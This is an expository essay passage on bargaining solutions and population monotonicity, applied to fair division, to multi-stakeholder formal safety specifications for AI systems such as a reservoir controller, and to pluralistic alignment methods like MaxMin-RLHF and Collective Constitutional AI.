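Several axioms in *Fair mixing* protect groups according to their size. Unanimous Fair Share requires that if s of the n parties have identical preferences, each of them gets at least s/n. In the town's decision, parties 1 and 2 each get 1/2 when they are on opposite sides, but once party 3 arrives and also supports A, parties 1 and 3 must each get at least 2/3. Party 1 therefore gains from the arrival, so no rule can satisfy both Unanimous Fair Share and population monotonicity.

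Strict Participation requires that every party gain by taking part, unless it would already get its full utility of 1 by staying away. Party 3 gets 1/2 even if it stays away, because party 1's presence secures that much for A. Party 3 can gain by taking part only if p rises, which also benefits party 1. Under leximin, nobody with an exact ally present has a reason to vote, but if all thousand supporters of A stayed away, each relying on the others to vote, A would get nothing. Aziz and colleagues worry that people who feel disenfranchised will stay away, leaving an inaccurate picture of opinion.

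People rarely have identical preferences, so *Fair mixing* also contains a stronger guarantee, called Average Fair Share. If s parties all like some outcome, their average utility must be at least s/n. The Nash solution satisfies this because, as before, the ratios of new to old utility add up to at most n in any move away from the Nash outcome. If the move is to an outcome that all s parties like, each of them gets utility 1, so the inverses of their old utilities add up to at most n and average at most n/s. Their old utilities must therefore average at least s/n.

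*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) gives an example with seven voters and three projects. Two voters approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. Since five voters approve a, their average utility must be at least 5/7, or about 0.714. The Nash solution spends 2/3 of the budget on a, 1/12 on b and 1/4 on c, which gives them an average of about 0.717. Leximin spends half on a and half on c, which gives them an average of 0.5.

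A rule can take account of how many people share an interest without maximizing the product of utilities. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* that under the Nash solution, a sports club's share of a budget can fall when one more voter approves it. They propose giving each voter an equal part of the budget. The voters who approve the most popular club spend their entire parts on it, and the procedure repeats with the remaining voters. In the seven-voter example, a receives 5/7 and c receives 2/7. Under this rule, extra approval never reduces a club's share, and groups get at least half of what Average Fair Share requires, but the outcome can be inefficient.

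A market argument also supports proportionality. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, give every inhabitant of a town one unit of token money to spend on lotteries over public projects. Each inhabitant faces personal prices, and an auctioneer carries out the lottery that raises the most revenue. In equilibrium, everyone chooses the same lottery. If the town is equally divided between two projects, each inhabitant faces a price of 2 for their favoured project and 0 for the other, so their one unit buys a 1/2 probability of the project they favour.

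With two supporters of A and one of B, the equilibrium prices are 1.5 for each supporter of A and 3 for the supporter of B, so the auctioneer collects 3 for either project. Each supporter of A can afford a probability of 2/3, and the supporter of B can afford 1/3. Allies get more because they split the price of a project they all enjoy.

Gul and Pesendorfer call an outcome equitable if it is the equal division, up to a change of units, in some more generous problem where the parties divide a fixed surplus. They prove that the equitable outcomes are exactly the equilibrium outcomes. These always include the Nash outcome and, with two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. In the town with two supporters of A and one of B, only the Nash outcome is equitable. But giving each person an equal budget already assumes that persons are what should count. If each policy's supporters shared a single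 unit of money, the same market would again produce an even split.

### Counting positions instead of persons

A defender of the axiom can therefore reply that each party stands for a position, so a thousand supporters of A make up one party and an even split treats the two positions equally. Aziz and colleagues accept that treating a like-minded group as one person is sometimes reasonable. Their example is a club that must offer its members important training, which everyone needs to be able to attend, however many others can make the same sessions. They think numbers should definitely matter when citizens divide a public budget or a broadcaster divides its airtime.

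Someone must then decide what counts as a single position. Suppose A comes in two designs, and one of its two supporters will accept only the first while the other will accept only the second. All three solutions then give each of the three positions 1/3, so the two designs together get 2/3. If both supporters would accept either design, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give A only 1/2. An organizer who groups opinions into positions can therefore change the result by defining the positions more narrowly or more broadly.

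A weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also account for numbers by giving each position a fraction of its ideal in proportion to its number of supporters. This produces the same split between A and B as the Nash solution. As long as the weights stay fixed, the arrival of a new position never benefits an old one. But another supporter of A raises A's weight and benefits everyone who already wanted A. The axiom then holds for positions but not for persons, so the original objection still applies.

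### Registering the same interest twice

Because the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions ignore duplicates, a party gains nothing by registering an exact copy of itself. This is useful when nobody can check who the parties are. Under the Nash solution, if party 1 registers a puppet that also claims to want A, party 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and more puppets raise it further, as with k newcomers in the cluster. Every rule that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share has this weakness, since it counts a puppet as a real supporter.

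A party can still gain by pretending that its interests differ from another's. In an example from *Fair mixing*, party 1 likes outcomes a and b, party 2 likes only b, and party 3 likes only c. Leximin divides the mixture evenly between b and c, so each party gets 1/2. If party 1 claims to like only a, leximin gives each outcome 1/3. Party 1's true utility is then 2/3, because it also likes b, while the other two parties fall to 1/3.

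Puppets can exploit the same weakness. Suppose A has two versions that party 1 likes equally. Party 1 declares that it likes only the first, and its puppet declares that it likes only the second. Against one supporter of B, each version gets a third, so party 1's true utility is 2/3. Population monotonicity still holds, because party 1's declared utility has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. The axiom limits parties' gains as measured by their declared preferences, so it protects against puppets only to the extent that those declarations are honest.

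One remedy is to bar parties from outcomes they claim to dislike. Aziz and colleagues prove that, when this is possible, no party can gain by lying under leximin. A club can turn members away from meetings they said they could not attend, and a cable broadcaster can block channels, but nobody can be excluded from a policy that binds everybody.

A party can also gain by lying about its preferences under the Nash solution, though not in this example, where party 1 gets 2/3 either way. A computer search done for *Fair mixing* found a case with 36 parties in which one gains by claiming to like an outcome it dislikes, even when parties can be barred from outcomes. An earlier theorem shows that no efficient rule can both guarantee each of n parties at least 1/n and prevent every profitable lie. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore have an advantage against crude duplication,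 but a determined manipulator can get around it.

### Private goods and shared decisions

Another reply is to confine the axiom to the division of private goods, where respect for numbers and population monotonicity are compatible. If parties 1 and 2 divide one unit of a good and a copy of party 1 joins, all three solutions give everyone 1/3. Party 1's side then gets 2/3 in total, up from 1/2, but each incumbent's own share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

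*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* draws a similar distinction for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Adding copies of a party does not change the outcome if every copy enjoys the same payoff, as the supporters of a policy do, but it does if the copies have to divide a payoff among themselves.

Confining the axiom in this way is difficult. The cluster case involves dividing private goods and the town's choice is a shared decision, but their feasible sets are the same, so any bargaining solution must treat them alike. Looking for feasible sets that only private goods can produce does not help. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, in their model, every feasible set can arise from an economy of private goods if the goods are defined suitably.

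The restriction thus requires a rule that also depends on what the parties are deciding about, which means giving up welfarism. That loss seems acceptable. Party 1's gain looks unfair in the cluster and fair in the town although the utilities are the same, so fairness depends on more than utilities.

### Recruiting allies and keeping others out

Under population monotonicity, no incumbent can gain by recruiting a newcomer, so none loses by keeping one out. If a party joins the town's decision with a third policy C that nobody else wants, each of the two incumbents falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and both would rather keep that party out. A second supporter of A would leave both incumbents at 1/2, so neither has a reason to help it in. If incumbents control admission, newcomers must rely on the incumbents' goodwill.

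Under the Nash solution, incumbents may disagree about admission because party 1 wants more supporters of A and party 2 wants to keep them out. If party 3 leaves, party 1's payoff falls from 2/3 back to 1/2, so party 2 has a reason to drive party 3 away or pay it to go. Under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, supporters of A can leave without affecting the others as long as one remains.

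Recruiting can also turn into a wasteful race. Suppose recruiting an ally lowers the recruiting party's utility by 0.05. When each side has one member, an ally adds 1/6, so both parties start recruiting. They stop when each side has five members, because one more ally would add only 1/22, or about 0.045. The split is still even, but parties 1 and 2 have each lost 0.2 by recruiting four allies and are left with 0.3 instead of 0.5.

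This waste counts heavily against the Nash solution if the recruits are puppets or have no stake in the decision. If they are residents who care about the policy but would otherwise have stayed at home, the parties have spent money on a more accurate count of opinion, as campaigns do before elections. A town that uses the Nash solution therefore needs a reliable register of who is entitled to take part. Under a population monotonic rule, the town has less need to check for exact duplicates, but it should not let the incumbents decide who may join.

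## Adding a stakeholder to a formal AI specification

Groups negotiating over what an AI system must do also face the question of who may join. Some researchers want developers to state the requirements mathematically and prove that the system meets them. If another group gains a say after deployment, the requirements may change, and the old proofs may no longer be enough.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

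In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term "guaranteed safe" for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this guarantee because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification.

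In the formal version, a policy determines, possibly at random, what the system does after any sequence of observations and actions. The specification assigns each policy a number from 0 to 1, given the world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, such as all values above 0.99.

Some uncertainties have no known probabilities, so the world model may contain a set of probability distributions. It can represent people, for instance, by listing everything they might do. A guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set, so a certified probability is a worst case.

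Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are much easier to write for some systems than others. Engineers can already specify that a robot should avoid collisions, but nobody knows how to state precisely that a chatbot should never give harmful advice.

### Whose preferences enter the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They also say that outsiders can inspect and challenge an explicit specification, and that parties who distrust one another can all check the same proof. They do not name a bargaining rule or mention population monotonicity.

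An earlier plan by Dalrymple did include a bargaining step. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe a "bargaining solver" that chooses among candidate policies after calculating each stakeholder's expected utility. They leave open who the stakeholders would be (possibilities include countries, religions, companies and future generations) and how much weight each would have.

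The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, took up the problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) warned that a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that those specifications will not reflect the views of everyone affected. In a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA then asked which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk. Markus Brill's team, one of the six listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, studies how to aggregate safety preferences.

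The programme has since changed direction. In the May 2026 version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges an early international consensus on such safeguards less likely and concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. She still asks for bargaining solutions, including ones that work with incomplete information about preferences. In their descriptions of this problem, neither ARIA nor Ammann chooses a rule, mentions population monotonicity or considers what should happen when stakeholders join or leave.

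Other work also treats preference aggregation as an open problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls balancing people's differing opinions a key direction for future work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose judging methods of collective control by the axioms of social choice theory. They count everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder and want stakeholders' relative weights to be decided democratically.

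### From utilities to thresholds

The bargaining model fits this framework if each stakeholder has one requirement that a policy either meets or fails to meet. Let cᵢ(π) be the certified probability that policy π meets stakeholder i's requirement. A specification then consists of one clause per stakeholder,

cᵢ(π) ≥ tᵢ,

and the bargaining solution chooses the thresholds t₁, …, tₙ. The feasible set contains every list of thresholds that some policy can be certified to meet.

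A certified probability is a reasonable measure of utility for a stakeholder who cares only about whether the requirement holds. Their utility is 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, so their expected utility equals the probability. If the stakeholder cares about degrees of success, a score between 0 and 1 can replace the probability.

The feasible set is comprehensive because any policy that meets a threshold of 0.9 also meets one of 0.8. It is convex because the system can choose between two policies at random. If it uses each half the time, each stakeholder's certified probability is at least the average of their values under the two policies.

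Each stakeholder needs a separate clause. A single clause on the probability that all requirements are met would not show how much each stakeholder gets. It would also be useless when two requirements cannot both be met.

Population monotonicity fits this setting. A clause with a threshold of zero requires nothing, so setting the newcomer's threshold to zero leaves the incumbents with the same threshold lists as before. The newcomer changes what the specification must balance but does not change the available policies or their effects.

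However, the world model may have to change. A newcomer concerned about water quality needs a model that describes it, and the added uncertainty may lower the probabilities that the verifier can certify for everyone. Kolly and Segerie expect that existing requirements may need revision when new concepts enter the model. If these changes alter the incumbents' opportunities, the axiom no longer applies.

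*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more fundamentally that representing people's values by a utility function ignores the possibility that those values are incommensurable. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. Such standards could still be written as clauses with thresholds, but a stakeholder with several incommensurable concerns would need several clauses, whereas the three bargaining solutions require a single number for each party.

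### A reservoir with two operating modes

Suppose an AI controller runs a reservoir and chooses one of two modes at random each week. The high-water mode keeps water in the reservoir, and the release mode sends it downstream.

Stakeholder 1 is a sailing club that needs the water to stay above its jetty all week. In the high-water mode, the verifier certifies a probability of 0.9 that this happens. Stakeholder 2 is a farm that needs water for irrigation, which the release mode provides with certified probability 0.6. Each stakeholder's certified probability is 0 in the other's mode. If the controller uses the high-water mode with probability p, the certified levels are 0.9p for the club and 0.6(1 − p) for the farm.

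Stakeholder 3, a fishery, joins later. Like the club, it wants high water, but it needs a greater depth, so the high-water mode meets its requirement with a certified probability of only 0.3. The fishery's certified level is therefore 0.3p. The table lists the thresholds in the order club, farm, fishery.

| Rule | Old thresholds | Old p | New thresholds | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.45, 0.30) | 1/2 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 2/3 |
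| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.45, 0.30) | 1/2 | (0.45, 0.30, 0.15) | 1/2 |
| Egalitarian | (0.36, 0.36) | 2/5 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 2/3 |

Under the Nash solution, a second supporter raises p from 1/2 to 2/3, as in the town's choice between two policies. The club's threshold therefore rises by a third. People who thought party 1 deserved to gain in the town may think it deserves to gain in the club too.

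Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each stakeholder gets half of its best certifiable level before and after the fishery joins. The fishery's new clause only guarantees what the old policy already provided. The egalitarian solution reduces the incumbents' thresholds from 0.36 to 0.20, because the fishery is hard to satisfy.

### What the old proof still covers

Under a population monotonic rule, an incumbent's threshold never rises when a stakeholder joins, so a proof that a policy meets the old threshold also proves that it meets the new one. As long as the world model stays the same, the old policy therefore satisfies every incumbent's clause, and only the newcomer's clause remains to be checked. This is an inference from the theory and does not appear in the works on guaranteed-safe AI described above.

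In the reservoir example, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the developer only has to prove that the old policy meets the fishery's requirement with probability 0.15. It does, so the controller can continue unchanged. Under the egalitarian solution, the old policy meets the requirement with probability only 0.12, below the threshold of 0.20, so the developer must find another policy and verify it against all three clauses.

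Under the Nash solution, the old policy fails two clauses. It gives the fishery 0.15 instead of 0.20 and the club 0.45 instead of the 0.60 now required. The operator has done nothing differently, but the controller no longer meets an incumbent's clause because another stakeholder has joined.

Such failures are unavoidable whenever the Nash solution raises an incumbent's threshold. The old Nash outcome is Pareto-optimal, so no policy can be certified to exceed one of the old thresholds while meeting the rest. The old policy therefore cannot be certified to meet a higher threshold.

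This reduces the proof work only to a limited extent, because a policy that fails the newcomer's clause has to be replaced, and the replacement needs a full set of proofs. The main benefit comes during the transition, when the operator can keep the old policy running and every incumbent still receives at least the guaranteed level while developers look for a new policy. This could matter for a reservoir or a power grid, which can't be switched off in the meantime.

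Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less effort over time, because developers can check new AI systems against existing specifications. That depends on the specifications staying the same. When they change, population monotonicity preserves part of the earlier work only if a stakeholder joins without altering the options of those already there.

### When a stakeholder withdraws

If the fishery gives up its claim, the thresholds return to their old values. Under a population monotonic rule, none of them will fall, but some may rise above what the current policy delivers.

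Under the egalitarian solution, the farm's threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.36, but the current policy gives it only 0.20. Under the Nash solution, the farm's threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which the current policy again fails to meet, and the club's threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.45, so the club loses part of its guarantee because the fishery has left. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves both thresholds and the policy unchanged.

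The operator can always return to the policy it used before the fishery joined. If it has kept the proofs and the world model has not changed, it does not need to verify that policy again. ARIA's original plans included a version-control system for world models and specifications, which could store the earlier versions.

The rules differ in when the operator can make this switch. Under a population monotonic rule, the earlier policy meets the remaining stakeholders' clauses before and after the fishery leaves. The operator can therefore restore it as soon as the fishery agrees, even if the formal withdrawal takes months. Under the Nash solution, an early switch would break the club's clause, because the earlier policy gives the club 0.45 and the threshold stays at 0.60 until the fishery has left.

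All of this assumes that the fishery's clause disappears. If the fishery closes its office but a law still protects the fish, the clause remains in force, and the relevant property is consistency. The Nash solution then leaves the other thresholds unchanged.

### Guaranteed and realized levels

A threshold is a minimum, and a policy may deliver more. After the fishery joins, the egalitarian solution guarantees the club only 0.20. But the fishery's threshold requires p, the fraction of time spent in high-water mode, to be at least 2/3, and the farm's requires it to be at most 2/3. The controller must therefore set p to exactly 2/3, which gives the club 0.60.

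The arrival lowers the club's guarantee from 0.36 to 0.20 but raises what it gets from 0.36 to 0.60. The egalitarian solution satisfies population monotonicity because the axiom, applied to thresholds, doesn't constrain the levels a policy delivers. With these numbers, the egalitarian and Nash solutions lead to the same policy and differ only in whether the club has a right to 0.60 or merely happens to receive it.

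This weakens the axiom's protection against self-interested recruiting. If the club cares about the water and not the wording of the specification, it has good reason to bring in the fishery. The farm has good reason to object, because its realized level falls from 0.36 to 0.20.

A designer could try to apply the axiom to realized levels by adding upper limits to the specification. The controller would then have to ensure that the club could sail in no more than 36 percent of weeks. The fishery needs high water in two thirds of weeks, so the controller could comply only by keeping the boats ashore some other way. It would be strange for a safety specification to require an AI system to frustrate a stakeholder when nobody benefits.

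The distinction also weakens the objection that population monotonic rules waste resources. In the earlier cluster example, holding party 1 to its share meant leaving processors idle. A specification can guarantee a stakeholder a low level while still allowing the system to provide more. Dalrymple wanted policies to combine safety guarantees with high performance in typical situations, so developers would have a reason to use any resources left after the thresholds are met.

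But someone must then decide who gets the surplus. When many policies meet the thresholds, the choice among them depends on the training objective. If that objective adds up all stakeholders' levels, it acts as a second rule for dividing benefits, which the stakeholders may never have discussed. If they negotiate only the thresholds, they leave the division of the surplus to the developer.

Certified levels can also understate the true ones. A sound verifier may overestimate the probability of failure but never underestimate it, and a worst-case world model can lower the certified level further. The club might be able to sail in 95 percent of high-water weeks when the verifier can certify only 90 percent. Stakeholders who want to plan or to hold the operator responsible need the guarantee, while those who only want good results should also look at the record of actual results.

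### What each rule needs to know

All three rules need a disagreement point. The example assumed that without the controller, no stakeholder would have any certified chance of getting what it wants. Now suppose the reservoir's current manual operation meets the club's requirement with probability 0.3. The club will then bargain over gains above 0.3.

With only the club and the farm present, the thresholds change from (0.45, 0.30) to (0.60, 0.20) under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and from (0.36, 0.36) to (0.54, 0.24) under the egalitarian solution. A better fallback therefore helps the club a great deal, and the farm may dispute how well the manual operation works.

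ARIA's original thesis suggests inaction as one possible baseline. Its sample specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. "Doing nothing" is clear when the system is new, but once it is running, incumbents can argue that it means keeping the current policy. The fishery would then get only the 0.12 or 0.15 that this policy provides, because any increase would hurt the farm. That amounts to a seniority rule, so newcomers have equal standing only if the original disagreement point still applies when they arrive.

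The egalitarian solution also needs a common scale. A 90 percent chance that nobody drowns is not equivalent to a 90 percent chance of good sailing, even though both are probabilities. A stakeholder's probability also depends on how it words its requirement. If the fishery accepted shallower water, the high-water mode might meet its requirement with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The egalitarian solution would then use that mode half the time instead of two thirds of the time, and the farm's threshold would be 0.30 instead of 0.20. A stakeholder can therefore gain by making its requirement harder to meet.

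A weak verifier has the same effect. If it could certify only a probability of 0.03 for the fishery, every threshold would fall to about 0.03, and each incumbent would keep 8 percent of its earlier guarantee. The fishery might be doing well, but everybody's guarantee would fall because one requirement is hard to prove. This is a plausible way the egalitarian solution's lack of a minimum guarantee could matter in practice.

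The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would leave p unchanged in these two cases, because both are scale invariant. But some rewordings are not changes of scale. For example, a system that avoids failure with probability 0.999 each day, independently of other days, avoids it for a year with probability 0.69. A stakeholder who states an annual requirement instead of a daily one can change the outcome under all three rules.

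Very high probabilities cause a related difficulty. Lowering a threshold from 0.9999 to 0.999 reduces a stakeholder's utility by less than a tenth of a percent, but it allows ten times as many failures. If existing operations already achieve 0.99 and the stakeholder counts only gains above that level, the same change reduces its gain by about 9 percent. For safety requirements, a realistic disagreement point may therefore matter more than the choice among the three rules.

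Computing the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires the best certifiable level for each stakeholder. Developers could estimate this level by training and verifying one policy for each stakeholder alone. But a better policy may exist, and proving that none does is much harder. If developers later find a policy that serves one stakeholder better, other stakeholders' thresholds may fall even though nobody has joined.

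ARIA suggested using multi-objective reinforcement learning to map the efficient trade-offs and then find a policy that implements the bargaining solution. This search could supply the feasible set for any of the three rules. It would not determine which fallback is legitimate or whether the stakeholders' requirements are equally important.

### Hard constraints as vetoes

Some stakeholders will refuse to bargain over safety. Suppose the club and the farm are the only stakeholders until a dam regulator joins and demands a certified flood probability of at most 0.03 percent in any week. The high-water mode carries a certified flood risk of 0.1 percent and the release mode carries none, so the controller may use the high-water mode at most 30 percent of the time.

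This is a veto of the kind discussed earlier. The regulator wants nothing else, so only the incumbents' thresholds remain to be set.

| Rule | Club and farm before | Club and farm after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.45, 0.30) | (0.27, 0.42) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.45, 0.30) | (0.21, 0.46) |
| Egalitarian | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.27, 0.27) |

The farm's threshold rises under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The old policy then violates both the regulator's limit and the farm's clause, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution loses its advantage in verification. Under the egalitarian solution, the old policy still satisfies both incumbents' clauses and violates only the regulator's.

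Vetoes would probably be common, since most requirements in the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe without having to specify everything people value. A developer who wants to keep existing proofs valid therefore has a reason to choose the egalitarian solution, provided that the stakeholders can agree on a common scale.

If every stakeholder is allowed to impose hard constraints, there may be nothing left to bargain over, and perhaps no policy that satisfies them all. The fishery could present its preferred depth as an absolute limit and get far more than any of the three rules would give it. Someone therefore has to decide which demands qualify as hard constraints.

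Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of a specification for autonomous driving, a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, which suggests how to organize the result. A reservoir's rulebook could put the flood limit first and leave the remaining choices to a bargaining solution. Population monotonicity would then apply when a new party adds a claim at the lower level, but each new rule at the top would change what the incumbents have to divide.

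## How current methods for combining groups' preferences respond to a new group

AI developers combine the preferences of several groups, usually without a formal specification. Some train a single model to serve every group, and others let the public vote on principles for a model. Many of these methods resemble one of the three bargaining solutions, but they are not necessarily population monotonic. A bargaining solution sets each party's utility directly, whereas these methods choose a model or a principle, and each group's utility depends on that choice.

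### One formula for several groups

Suppose a lender estimates income from age and must use the same formula for every group of applicants. *Maximin Relative Improvement* treats the choice of formula as a bargaining problem among the groups. Without an agreement, everyone gets a baseline prediction, such as the overall average. A group's relative improvement is the fraction of the possible reduction in its prediction error that the common formula achieves:

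(baseline error − error of the common formula) / (baseline error − error of the group's own best formula).

The method maximizes the smallest relative improvement. For two groups, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Older methods that maximize the smallest absolute improvement give the egalitarian solution, and those that minimize the largest shortfall from a group's best formula give the equal loss solution.

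The experiments use 2018 survey data on the incomes of full-time employees in all 50 US states. Each of the 400 comparisons splits the employees into two groups by sex or race and predicts income from one feature, such as age or education. In 26 percent of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. There, the equal loss rule gave non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than under the baseline, at −74 percent of theirs. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57 percent.

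The equal percentages follow from the definition, so they don't show that the method is fair. The more useful finding is that groups often differ enough for the choice of rule to matter. Using all four features narrows the gap in North Dakota, but non-white workers still have about three times as much to gain.

Every experiment has two groups, and a third can break population monotonicity. Suppose the formula is a single number s, the extra pay it predicts for each year of experience. The correct number b differs between groups, and the baseline predicts no extra pay. With squared errors, a group's relative improvement is

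1 − (s − b)²/b².

If b is 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, the method selects s = 4/3, and both groups get 89 percent of their possible improvement. If group 3 then joins with b = 4, the method selects s = 1.6, and groups 1 and 3 get only 64 percent each. Group 2 rises to 96 percent because s has moved closer to 2, the value that suits it best.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would also hold group 2 to 64 percent, but only under comprehensiveness, which here means that a group's prediction error can be raised at will. *Maximin Relative Improvement* acknowledges that it usually can't be. The paper proves that leximin, the version of the solution it uses for more than two groups, is unaffected by this, but leximin is not population monotonic.

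The method also lacks the Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee that an incumbent keeps at least half its utility when one newcomer arrives. If group 3's number is 100, the method selects s ≈ 1.98, and group 1 falls from 89 percent to 4 percent. The guarantee depends on the assumption that a newcomer's ideal outcome leaves nobody below the disagreement point. That assumption can fail here because a group's ideal is its own best formula, even if that formula predicts badly for everyone else.

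A new group may also change the baseline, which serves as the disagreement point. In the experiments, the baseline is the average income in the data, so adding a richer or poorer group would move it, and population monotonicity would no longer apply.

### Training on the worst-off group's reward

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical way to represent several viewpoints is to group these people into clusters, by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward model to each cluster.

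*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combines such reward models with an egalitarian rule. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's. The language model trained with it beat the original model in 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. Training on the worst-off group raised these win rates to 57.5 and 60 percent. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, which used only 50 prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

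According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this and similar methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but some of the links to social choice theory rest on preprints.

When a group joins, the lowest reward across groups cannot rise, because the model has one more group to satisfy. This is the only part of population monotonicity that the method guarantees, so an existing group that is not the worst off can still gain, as group 2 did with the pay formula.

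The clustering method may not treat a new group as a separate party, because the developer sets the number of clusters in advance. If that number stays at two when a third kind of user arrives, the method assigns the new users to the existing clusters, where they change an incumbent group's reward model.

Rewards may also not be comparable across groups. A group's preference comparisons reveal only the differences between its rewards, so adding 10 to all of them leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the method may then stop treating that group as the worst off. An egalitarian rule therefore needs all groups' rewards to share a zero as well as a unit.

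*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies similar objectives to collecting feedback, studying how to divide a fixed feedback budget among subgroups. It shows that maximizing average utility can leave some subgroups' requirements unmet even when the budget could meet them all, and that suitable weights can correct this. If feedback helps only the subgroup that provides it, the budget is a single divisible good, and no incumbent gains when another subgroup joins. But a newcomer's feedback may also help an incumbent if their preferences overlap.

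### Multiplying the parties' rewards

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate reward function for each party and then chooses one policy for all of them. It analyses three objectives: the average of the parties' rewards, the lowest of them, and their product, known as the Nash objective.

In one paper's opening example, party 1's rewards from three possible responses are 1, 1/2 and 0, and party 2's are 0, 1/2 and 1. A reward model trained on both parties' pooled comparisons gives all three responses the same score. If the developer keeps the parties' rewards separate, the Nash and egalitarian objectives both select the second response, which gives each party 1/2.

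The full method adds the same constant to every reward to keep all the parties' values positive. Comparisons cannot determine this constant, and Zhong and colleagues note that it can change which policy is best. It can also change whether an incumbent gains when a new party joins.

With only parties 1 and 2, the Nash objective selects the middle response whether the constant is 0.1 or 1. Suppose party 3 joins with the same rewards as party 1. If the constant is 0.1, the Nash objective still selects the middle response. If the constant is 1, it selects the first response, because the product is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for that response and 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 for the middle one. Party 3's arrival then raises party 1's original reward from 1/2 to 1. The egalitarian objective selects the middle response in every case.

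In bargaining terms, the constant sets how far the disagreement point lies below the worst response. The comparisons provide no information about where that point should be, so a developer who uses the Nash objective has to choose it on other grounds.

A newcomer can also benefit incumbents by supplying data. Zhong and colleagues assume that all the parties' rewards depend on a few common features, so one party's comparisons help identify the features that matter to another. Their bound on the estimation error is the square root of a sum in which the term for learning the common features is inversely proportional to the number of parties, while another term grows only logarithmically. An incumbent could therefore gain from a more accurate estimate of its preferences. This would not violate population monotonicity, since the newcomer has brought a resource that improves the available policies.

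Zhong and colleagues take the set of parties and their weights as given. They also assume that parties give honest feedback, although they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs can reward a party for misreporting its preferences.

### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Public consultations can combine groups' views without a reward model. *Computing Consensus* (2026) describes Polis, open-source software created by the Computational Democracy Project. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, and it can score each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If a group's rate is its utility, choosing the highest-scoring statement is the Nash rule without lotteries.

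In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used this score to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. A sample of 1,002 US adults cast 38,252 votes, and Polis found two opinion groups. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the researchers had 275 statements. They took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the developer's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723.

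Anthropic, the developer, describes the selection as keeping every statement that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. A score of 0.723 implies that at least 72.3 percent of each group agreed. But requiring that score is stricter than requiring 72.3 percent agreement in each group, since a statement with 80 percent agreement in both groups scores only 0.64.

A third group would lower the score of every statement that it did not fully support. If the cut-off stayed at 0.723, the list could only get shorter, so no incumbent would gain a statement it liked. If all groups agreed at the same rate, a statement would need 85 percent agreement to pass with two groups, 90 percent with three and 97 percent with ten. If the number of statements were fixed instead, each one that dropped out would be replaced by another, which one incumbent might prefer. Huang and colleagues fixed the number,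 so their procedure can violate population monotonicity.

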